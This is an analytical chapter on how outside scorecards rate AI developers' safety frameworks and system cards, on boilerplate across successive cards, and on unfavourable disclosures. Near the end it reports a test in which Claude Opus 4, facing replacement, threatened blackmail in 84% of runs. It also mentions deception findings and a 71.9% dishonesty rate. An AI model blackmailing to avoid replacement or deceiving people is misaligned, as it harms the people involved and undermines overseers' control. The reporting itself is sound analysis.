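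## What external scorecards and trackers measure

Few people would check a long list of changes to a safety framework themselves, so most rely on someone else's assessment. Several groups now publish scores for AI developers, but the scores can differ widely. In December 2025, one scorecard of public documentation ranked xAI among the leaders, while another ranked it joint last.

External scorecards often measure different things. The developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, might publish a great deal about it, including how much water its data centre used, but promise very little in its safety framework. The company might keep all of those weak promises, and Heron might still be dangerous. Disclosure, the strength of a company's promises, its record of keeping them and the safety of its models all need separate scores.

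### Scoring disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern how people get and use it. Only a few concern severe risks, and disclosing risk thresholds earns the same single point as disclosing an organisation chart.

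IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, and the average was just over 40. IBM isn't among the twelve developers that METR listed as having safety frameworks. That may not matter much, because its Granite models are far from the most capable, but anyone who read its score as a safety grade would be misled.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated, but in 2025 they also rewrote the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and how people use the models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Comparing the same companies over time removes the effect of the new companies but not of the new indicators. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic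 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Harder questions alone would probably have produced more even losses, so some of these companies do seem to have become more secretive.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. In 2024 every company had to submit its own report. In 2025 seven did so and the researchers compiled the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Mistral was one of the six, which may explain part of its drop in score, although Anthropic was also among them and lost only 5 points.

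The models scored included o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so the 2025 results mostly describe documents from the first half of that year. Reed and colleagues graded reports on the same three models against the STREAM standard for biology tests, and the two studies found similar gaps. Wan and colleagues report that companies usually publish test results but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

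### Scoring promises

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scores the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) grades all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for decent but incomplete coverage and 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

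Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). These scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best of the twelve on each criterion, is 54%, three times the median of 18%.

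All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven got nothing for internal audit.

SaferAI used 65 criteria in an earlier round, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) reported. Anthropic scored 35% and OpenAI 33% in that round, so the leaders' scores barely changed in the later one. Scores from the first edition, in 2024, aren't comparable because SaferAI then counted system cards and research papers as well as frameworks.

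Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their method is that it scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. Heron's developer could raise its High threshold from 20 of 40 break-in tasks to 39. The promise would be just as exact and presumably earn the same marks, but Heron could become very good at hacking before it triggered any safeguards. A company can similarly get credit for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

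Anthropic's 34% is also a score for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers graded that policy instead of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because it was more comprehensive. That was reasonable for comparing companies, but it means that the framework, which is the document California can enforce, has no score.

### Scoring whether companies kept their promises

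Academic researchers scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023, and nine more joined within about a year. The average score was 54% and the highest was 83.3%. The scores cover a period before SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, when a company that broke its commitments risked little more than bad publicity. They are a useful baseline, but they don't measure how well companies comply with the law now.

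The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker assesses whether sixteen companies kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. Just after the deadline in February 2025, the Midas Project (2025) reported that most of them, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it. This test is strict enough to group Meta, which had published a framework, with Mistral, which hadn't. The tracker also grades each company, but the Midas Project advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. Each grade combines an opinion of how good the commitment is on paper with whatever evidence exists that the company carried it out, so a poor grade could reflect either a weak commitment or a failure to carry it out.

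Mistral still had no framework in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues list five other companies that made the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

An entry in Watchtower, the Midas Project's other tracker, is evidence that a policy's text changed. Readers still have to judge whether the change matters, as Zhu did to calculate the silent revision rate.

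Any score for keeping promises favours companies whose promises are few or vague, so xAI's exact limit on dishonesty would put it at a disadvantage. A high score is therefore impressive only if the promises themselves also score well.

### Scoring the whole company

The AI Safety Index comes closest to a general safety grade. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about. The experts could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade. On its scale, 2.0 is a C and 3.0 is a B.

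| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its average dropped by 0.03. The Future of Life Institute lists a score of 2.28 as a C in its scorecard but as a C+ in its discussion of the results.

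The overall score also combines dangerous capability evaluations with very different subjects, such as whistleblowing, watermarks, military contracts and lawsuits over suicides. The "risk assessment" grade is more relevant to system cards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that category both fell from B to C+ between December 2025 and July 2026, which is some evidence against the view that the best cards have improved.

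The fall might reflect stricter reviewers, since the panel gained a member and the models had become more dangerous. But the reviewers also complained that none of the companies had run human uplift trials on the models the institute selected. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm, and Anthropic had run them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A card can therefore describe its written tests more fully than the previous one did and still contain weaker evidence about what people could do with the model.

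Anthropic's grade for its safety framework, by contrast, rose from C+ to B- in the first edition published after the company dropped its commitment to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the institute's summary praises the framework's definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. The reviewers probably gave Anthropic credit for a fuller document even though its best-known promise had weakened. Nobody outside the institute can check this, because it keeps the individual grades confidential.

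### How xAI came near the top

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, built a scorecard that needs no human scorers and cost less than $3 to run on 50 models. For each topic on a checklist, software searches the web for what a developer has published about a model, including system cards, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then label the topic "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the software uses the majority label. It combines the topics into a total using fixed weights, with 25% for safety evaluations and 20% for critical risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks.

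xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic came out among the leaders, at about 80%. Other scorers thought much less of xAI:

| Scorer | What the score measures | xAI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Mamirov and colleagues | How fully public documents cover a checklist | About 80%, among the leaders |
| Wan and colleagues | Disclosure of 100 kinds of information | 14 out of 100, joint last of 13 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Commitments in the safety framework | 16%, joint eighth of 12 |
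| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Overall safety practice | D, fourth of 8 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Overall safety practice | F, seventh of 9 |

Some of the gap between the two disclosure scores comes from timing. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reported that xAI had shared no information about its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. Mamirov and colleagues examined the card for Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025, after xAI had become more open and begun to publish system cards. The two checklists also differ, because the Transparency Index gives far more weight to data, computing power and how people use the models.

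Timing doesn't explain the contrast with xAI's other grades. The Atlas gives a company marks for covering a topic in detail, whatever the details are. "Deception behaviors" is worth 4% of the total. xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 named the test it used and gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, which should count as detailed. A card that reported 5% on the same test would get the same marks. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that scored above 50%, but the Atlas has no way to take points off for exceeding that limit.

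A disclosure score is right not to deduct points for bad results, since that would give companies a reason to hide them. But Mamirov and colleagues call their total "compliance", which encourages readers to treat it as more than a measure of disclosure. Their checklist draws on Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, but that annex sets out the paperwork for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act's requirements for general-purpose models are elsewhere.

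The labels are also uncertain. The researchers don't report comparing them with a human scorer's labels, and they say the checklist has 23 subsections, but their table lists 36.

Software also has trouble finding the right passage. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for information about how to use a model, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. This variety makes scoring by headings unreliable. Most of the documents came from a sample of 100 cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model, so the count shows little about how the largest developers organise their system cards. The researchers suggest that every developer publish 20 to 30 essential fields in a standard machine-readable format. That would make each topic easier to find, but it wouldn't help anyone judge what the developer wrote about it.

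### Writing to the rubric

Once companies know the criteria, they can and do add text to satisfy them. When the Transparency Index asked companies to submit reports in 2024, each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For three companies, including AI21 Labs, the new material accounted for about half of their points.

In this case, writing disclosures to fit the rubric was mostly good, because a company that discloses how much computing power it used tells people something they didn't know. The benefit may not last, though. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score had risen from 25 in 2023 to 66.

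Companies can add promises to their documents much more easily than facts. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. SB 53 now makes it riskier for a large developer to make commitments for this reason.

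SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, and the researchers disclose this. G42's framework came third, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's, and the connection is a fair reason to doubt that ranking. But it did not earn G42 a high score, since the framework still got only 24%.

In reply to the objection, Mamirov and colleagues argue that their labels require specific information and not just a heading, that three language models are harder to fool than one, and that comparisons with other companies and earlier scores will expose anyone who inflates a score. The first argument holds up to a point, since the weak entry for Heron would probably count only as "mentioned". The second is doubtful because language models often make similar mistakes. The third fails if every company learns to write for the same checklist.

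A rubric is hardest to exploit when a company can satisfy it only by doing something costly, such as paying for an independent audit and publishing the result, rather than by writing a paragraph about the importance of audits.

### Public documents and partisan scorers

Companies can fairly complain that scorers see only what is public, so a careful company that writes little may score worse than a careless one that writes a lot. Stelling and colleagues accept this, but reply that they chose practices a company ought to document publicly, so a framework with a low score is inadequate at face value even if the staff are doing excellent work. This is a good defence of a scorecard that rates documents, because outsiders can't hold a company to commitments they have never seen.

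That defence is weaker for the AI Safety Index, which grades the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute admits that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It tries to fill the gaps with a survey. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, and xAI, for the first time, was not among them. The answers add new information, such as OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, but they are still the companies' own accounts.

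Some scorers are also campaigners. The Midas Project accuses companies of breaking the law, and the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Sneha Revanur, one of the institute's seven reviewers, founded Encode, whose general counsel sided against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

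A company can reasonably oppose such a ban and still test its models well, so the endorsement does not belong in a measure of safety practice. It probably makes little difference to the result, because it is only one of ten indicators in one of six areas. The institute also says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, left the grading to them and published the evidence they used.

Academics can also have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say they finalised every score before then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

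Scorecards are better judged by whether an outsider could challenge a particular score than by whether the scorer has opinions. SaferAI does best by this standard. Stelling and colleagues published a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, in more than 100,000 words. A company that thinks it deserves 50% for a criterion instead of 25% can find the exact passage to dispute. Grades in the AI Safety Index are much harder for companies to challenge, because a reviewer may grade a whole area with only a brief justification or none.

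SaferAI and the institute's panel have different outlooks, but both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. This agreement is only partly reassuring because the two scores aren't fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks.

External scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The institute also rates Google well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each scorer counts. Meta's framework sets out its threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly, while Google's hedges more. Google scores higher on the other scorecards because of its safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues' ranking is therefore more useful for comparing how firm the companies' commitments are,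 and the other two for comparing how much safety work they do.

### Are the companies becoming more alike?

If competition or regulation were pushing companies towards a common standard, their scores should converge. Among the seven companies that appear in all three editions of the AI Safety Index in the table above, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 2.27 points in July 2025, 1.65 in December 2025 and 2.19 in July 2026. It narrowed and then widened mainly because DeepSeek's score rose and then fell. The top three are a little closer than a year earlier, with 0.65 points between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, down from 0.88. But since December 2025, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek have all fallen further behind them.

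Scores on the Transparency Index have spread out even more clearly at the top, where the highest score rose from 54 in 2023 to 85 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The best evidence of convergence is in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, ended up in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. This theory is plausible and fits Microsoft's decision to reduce its framework discussions to the legal minimum, but the five companies could also have ended up in the middle for different reasons.

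Very different documents can receive similar total scores. In SaferAI's assessment, xAI and NVIDIA both scored 16%, but xAI got 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while NVIDIA got 14% for each.

The peer ceiling, which combines the highest score any company received on each criterion, is further evidence that the frameworks differ in substance. If one company's framework were the best on every criterion, the ceiling would equal that company's score. Anthropic has the highest overall score, at 34%, but the ceiling is 54%, so other companies must have scored higher than Anthropic on many criteria. The true difference is probably smaller than 20 percentage points, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion tends to select scores that were too generous.

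None of the scorecards published more than once shows the industry improving. The Transparency Index fell in 2025, and SaferAI's scores for the leading frameworks stayed about the same. Only the AI Safety Index covers the period since SB 53 took effect. The average score for the eight companies in both of its last two editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, with xAI and DeepSeek accounting for most of the drop and the three leaders' scores hardly changing.

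## Whether the documents repeat and resemble one another

Most scorecards grade what a document covers, so a company can score well with text copied from its previous system card. Critics call such text boilerplate, meaning text that could appear unchanged in the document for a different model or company.

Documents can resemble one another for different reasons. A developer may reuse text from one model's card in the next. Companies may cover the same risks under similar headings, or take the same wording from a law or template. Copying between cards can be a sign that a developer gave the new model little thought, but shared headings are not.

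Developers publish these documents so often that some copying is inevitable. Anthropic issued six system cards between late May and late September 2026, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards has 16 Gemini entries dated 2026.

### Measuring boilerplate

Accounting researchers have studied boilerplate for years because American law makes listed companies write so much of it. Since 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required a section on risk factors in annual reports. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) examined annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that they became longer, more repetitive and less specific. New accounting and SEC requirements explained most of the extra length, and three topics, including risk factors, accounted for nearly all of it.

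Researchers measure repetition by searching for runs of words that also appear in the company's previous report, or in many other companies' reports. A simple version is:

overlap = *R* ÷ *N*

*N* is the number of words in the new text, and *R* is the number of those words that belong to a run of at least four words that also appears in the old text.

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured specificity instead. They counted names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. The weak system card entry for Heron, the invented model from earlier, has 44 words and names nothing except Heron, so its specificity is zero if the model's own name is ignored.

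Requiring companies to disclose risks can produce a lot of stock text and still get some information out of them. Hope and colleagues found that investors reacted more strongly to more specific risk sections. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them.

System cards may not develop the same way, because SB 53 does not give companies similar protection for listing more risks. American securities law gives a company some protection for its forecasts if it adds meaningful warnings, so its lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can think of.

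Nobody appears to have published a measurement of text overlap between successive system cards from the leading developers. Zhu compared versions of safety frameworks, not cards. The nearest attempt is *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), which compares model cards on Hugging Face with a draft documentation template. It scores how closely the tables of contents match and how often the same words occur, then checks whether cards closer to the template belong to models with more downloads and likes. This could show whether developers follow a template, but not whether they copy from their previous cards.

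Counting words can also seriously understate how much a card has changed. Two weeks after publishing its June 2026 card, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the summary from "low" to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September, it raised the assessment to "low" for the next model because recent incidents had made the company less certain. That was among the most important changes between the two cards, but it would barely affect any word count.

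### Biological risk in two Anthropic cards

Anthropic's June card covers Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its September card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Each card organizes its summary of chemical and biological risk around Anthropic's two thresholds. CB-1 is for help with known weapons, and CB-2 is for replacing the rare experts needed for new ones.

The table gives an original hand count of the overlap between each passage in the September summary and its June counterpart, using the formula above.

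| Passage in the September card | Words | Overlap with June |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1, definition | 55 | 100% |
| CB-1, assessment of the model | 100 | 75% |
| CB-2, definition | 93 | 96% |
| CB-2, assessment of the model | 114 | 14% |

The definitions ought to match, since even one word can change what a commitment covers. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Opus 4.6, which had misquoted a commitment from the previous card as applying to "all future models" rather than "all future frontier models", a smaller group.

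The 75% overlap in the CB-1 assessment looks worse. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 gave information specific enough to save even experts a lot of time. In September it replaced this with a statement that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than earlier models it had already treated as CB-1, which could be said of almost any successor. But Anthropic has little left to prove, because it assumes both models have CB-1 capabilities and applies the same safeguards to them.

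CB-2 is where the verdict is in doubt, and there Anthropic rightly wrote nearly all of the assessment afresh.

The tests behind the verdicts show the same mixture:

| Part of the section | Reused | Changed | Specific to Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Definition and list of safeguards | Comparison with earlier models replaces evidence about this one | The model's name |
| New weapons (CB-2) | Definition, apart from four added words | No warning in the summary about theft by a hostile state | A list of the model's weaknesses |
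| Tests with people | An exercise on a crop disease | No separately described uplift trials; a new exercise with Anthropic's own science fellows | Experts' ratings and the teams' results |
| Automated tests | The same five tests | New software for the virology test | The scores |

Readers can compare the June and September results of the crop disease exercise only because Anthropic kept the task the same. Each time, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered fungus. In June, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which Anthropic called its strongest sign of CB-2 ability. In September, the teams with a specialist did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With five or six teams each time, the difference could easily be chance.

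Changing a test's method can change its scores, as the virology test shows. Under the old software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new software they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so the two models swapped places. Anthropic disclosed both sets of figures and said the differences weren't meaningful. If it had updated the software without saying so, readers would have compared Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 with scores from the old software.

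Anthropic reused one heading that seems no longer to fit its tests. In June, it described two trials under the heading "Expert red teaming and uplift trials". In one, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. The September card has the same heading, but Anthropic describes no such trial under it or in the results of its tests with people. It may be counting the exercise with its science fellows as a trial, though it mentions no comparison group for that exercise. A reader skimming the list of methods would reasonably assume that Anthropic had run trials like those in June.

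In its September card, Anthropic also added a sentence saying that it may skip uplift trials for models that "do not push the frontier". In the same card, it calls Mythos 5.1 its most capable model and says the model advances the frontier in coding and problem-solving. Anthropic found only modest gains in biology, so skipping the trials may have been sensible, but it should have said plainly whether it skipped them.

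### Stock phrases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI opens its cards with a short risk classification and a numbered list of what readers most need to know. The classification is worded identically in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview and the full release, as it should be, since both cover the same three models. The list grew from five items in the preview card to six in the full release card.

The classification ends by claiming that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". This repeats the Preparedness Framework's condition for releasing a High model. The same sentence could appear in the card for every High model OpenAI releases, because releasing one without meeting that condition would break OpenAI's own rule. The sentence states OpenAI's decision, and readers have to look elsewhere in the card for the reasons.

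OpenAI kept the numbered list for GPT-6 Astra but changed its content. One item says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a comparison that could not have come from Sol's card. Another item consists mostly of general remarks about the value of monitoring, but it adds one useful fact, that OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which takes significant computing power. OpenAI repeated that whole item in a separate safety overview. The repetition gives readers more text without more information, but it does no other harm.

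Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) open with the same two sentences about the purpose of model cards. This is Google's most obvious boilerplate, and it is harmless.

A paragraph in Google DeepMind's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro explains how Google identifies scenarios in which Gemini 3 Pro could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google drew on published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and its own experts' judgement, and it admits that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. All of this would remain true if the name of any other powerful model replaced "Gemini 3 Pro". A method can reasonably be general, but the model's name makes this general text look specific, and software that counts names would count it as a specific detail.

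### Reusing an argument

A developer can repeat its reasoning in new words, which no measure of overlap would detect. In three cards from 2026, Anthropic argued that a model was acceptable partly because a more capable one already existed. It wrote in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's capability frontier, wrote much the same of Sonnet 5 in June, and compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 in July.

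This resembles OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 and has the same weak points. The argument also couldn't be used for Mythos 5, which was stronger than any model before it. Anthropic acknowledged this in its June card, writing that it couldn't rely on a limit "inherited from a more capable prior model" and had tested the model directly against its threshold for automated research.

That threshold concerns AI that could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below it because the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and because Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress from AI. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "for the same reasons".

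By November this reasoning was harder to defend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected when Anthropic again placed its new model below the threshold. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic can reply that 1.9 is less than 2 and that METR may not be measuring the same thing. But when the best outside estimate is so close to the threshold, Anthropic needs to give a new argument for its conclusion, even if the conclusion hasn't changed.

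Reuse also leads readers to skim. Mowshowitz, one of the few outsiders to review these cards at length, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the three previous cards had been "very similar documents" and that he would skim what hadn't changed much. In November he wrote that the section on training had no meaningful differences from earlier versions. Even a dedicated reader may miss a change in a familiar passage, so developers should mark such changes. Anthropic already lists the corrections it makes to a card after publication, and it could also list the differences from the previous model's card.

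### Shared structure

METR identified nine elements that recur across the twelve published frameworks. Counting by company gives a clearer picture of how alike the frameworks are than counting by element:

| Elements present | Developers |
|---|---|
| All nine | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Eight | Amazon |
| Seven | Magic |
| Six | xAI |
| Five | Naver, NVIDIA |
| Four | Cohere |

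Half of the twelve developers use the same outline, and most cover similar risks. Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and at least ten cover cyberattacks, though only six cover AI that automates AI research. Cohere is the main exception, concentrating on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

Frameworks with the same outline can differ in substance. Microsoft's and Anthropic's both contain all nine elements, yet SaferAI gave Anthropic's nearly twice the score of Microsoft's. METR itself warns that each policy is unique, and notes that xAI and Magic relied on numerical benchmarks much more than most of the others did.

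The counts are also weak evidence that the frameworks are becoming more alike. METR was looking for common elements, so it was bound to find some. In its original study of August 2024, every policy had capability thresholds. By December 2025 only nine of twelve did, because some companies that published later left them out. The frameworks have therefore become more varied on this point as more companies have adopted them.

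SB 53 may make the frameworks' outlines more alike, though only on some subjects. Its list includes thresholds, security, governance and updates, which most frameworks already covered. It doesn't include full elicitation or conditions for halting development, the two elements METR found least often, so a company that follows the list closely could leave out both.

### Shared wording

The frameworks often express similar ideas in different words. On biology, most developers with thresholds separate helping an unskilled person make a known weapon from helping an expert make a new one, but they describe the people differently. Anthropic refers to "basic technical backgrounds", G42 to "introductory biology experience" and Magic to a "non-expert". OpenAI counts someone with a basic relevant technical background as a "novice", while Microsoft gives a science education as an example of a "medium-skilled"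 person, so the same chemistry graduate could fit both descriptions.

Companies' thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Other companies' thresholds often name no baseline. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and reach different verdicts, both correct by their own definitions. Common wording for thresholds would help readers compare companies, although critics usually object that the documents sound too similar.

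Some of the phrases these documents share come from laws. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework opens by referring to "high-impact capabilities", a term from the EU's AI Act, and to "Safety and Security Frameworks", the Code of Practice's name for such documents. In April 2026, Google DeepMind made several of the framework's rules stricter but kept almost the same opening, so a critic who read only the first page would have missed the changes.

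System cards also contain compulsory text. Anthropic's June and September cards both use a few stock lines, with links to its usage policy and support page, to cover the languages, intended uses and contact details that SB 53 requires. The September card adds a paragraph naming California's law and the EU's Code. All of this is boilerplate, but it takes up less than a page and readers know where to find it.

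Templates could have a larger effect. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a complete framework for an imaginary developer. Its headings include the qualifications of evaluation teams, independent external assessors and "promotion of a healthy risk culture", a phrase from the Code. A small company with no safety lawyers would benefit from starting with this template. But if it copied the passage on risk culture without changing how it works, its framework would read well without its culture improving. Meyer and Rowan described this gap between paper and practice.

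So far there is little sign that companies copy wholesale from one another. The clearest borrowing is from a company's own framework or from a law. For example, the deadline in Anthropic's compliance framework closely follows the statute.

### Length and depth

The documents differ most in length. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment in June 2024. By April 2026, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview had more than 200, including a psychologist's analysis of the model. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) and *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) give page counts for two cards in between, and commentators in July 2026 gave them for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

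| Document | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 card | November 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro framework report | November 2025 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 card | February 2026 | 212 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | June 2026 | 319 |
| GPT-5.6 card | July 2026 | 77 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card | September 2026 | At least 210 |
| Gemini 4 Argon safety and security report | October 2026 | More than 90 |

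In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's latest system card was about 12 times as long as Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro. By October, Anthropic's newest document in the table was only a little over twice as long as Google's, because Google's was much longer than before and Anthropic's was about a third shorter.

These totals exaggerate the difference in how much the companies write about danger. Google's reports cover severe risks, and Google DeepMind publishes a separate model card that summarises them. Anthropic puts everything in one document. Its June card has 56 pages on general capabilities, such as coding and finance, and 34 on the model's welfare. Without those two parts, the September card would be about 145 pages.

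The contents pages also show where Anthropic made its cuts:

| Part of the card | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk | 16 pages | 16 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 12 | 14 |
| Alignment assessment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| General capabilities | 56 | 40 |

The alignment assessment, which examines whether the model deceives people or pursues goals of its own, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the reduction. In June it included 14 pages on whether the model could tell it was being tested. The September contents page lists no section on this, though Anthropic may cover it under other headings. The coverage of weapons is no shorter in September, but the card may contain much less about deception.

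Longer system cards seem to give more information, up to a point. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination and comparisons between models than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed. But it also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depended on internal software, private methods or very large computing budgets.

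In a year, Google has come much closer to Anthropic in the number of pages it devotes to severe risks. However, Simula found that even the longest card often lacks the detail an outsider would need to repeat a test, and that similar practices are common across the industry.

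## Unfavourable findings and outside review

Several system cards contain a good deal of bad news. This is the best argument against calling them defensive paperwork, because a company that wanted its cards only to protect it from blame would leave bad news out. The last of the four tests for such paperwork is whether a document contains findings that damage its author, so it matters how damaging these findings are.

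### Four embarrassing results

In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that a newer AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In 84% of runs it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, but the blackmail made headlines.

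In the same card, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had examined an early version and advised against deploying it. Anthropic said it had since fixed the underlying problem.

Claude's developer was unusual in testing for blackmail and publishing the result, but the result made Claude itself look unusually dangerous. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites later tests that found similar behaviour in models from several leading developers. A company that had never tested for blackmail would have had a more favourable system card and better press coverage.

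OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity also had a downside because of the safeguards that came with it. OpenAI warned customers that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

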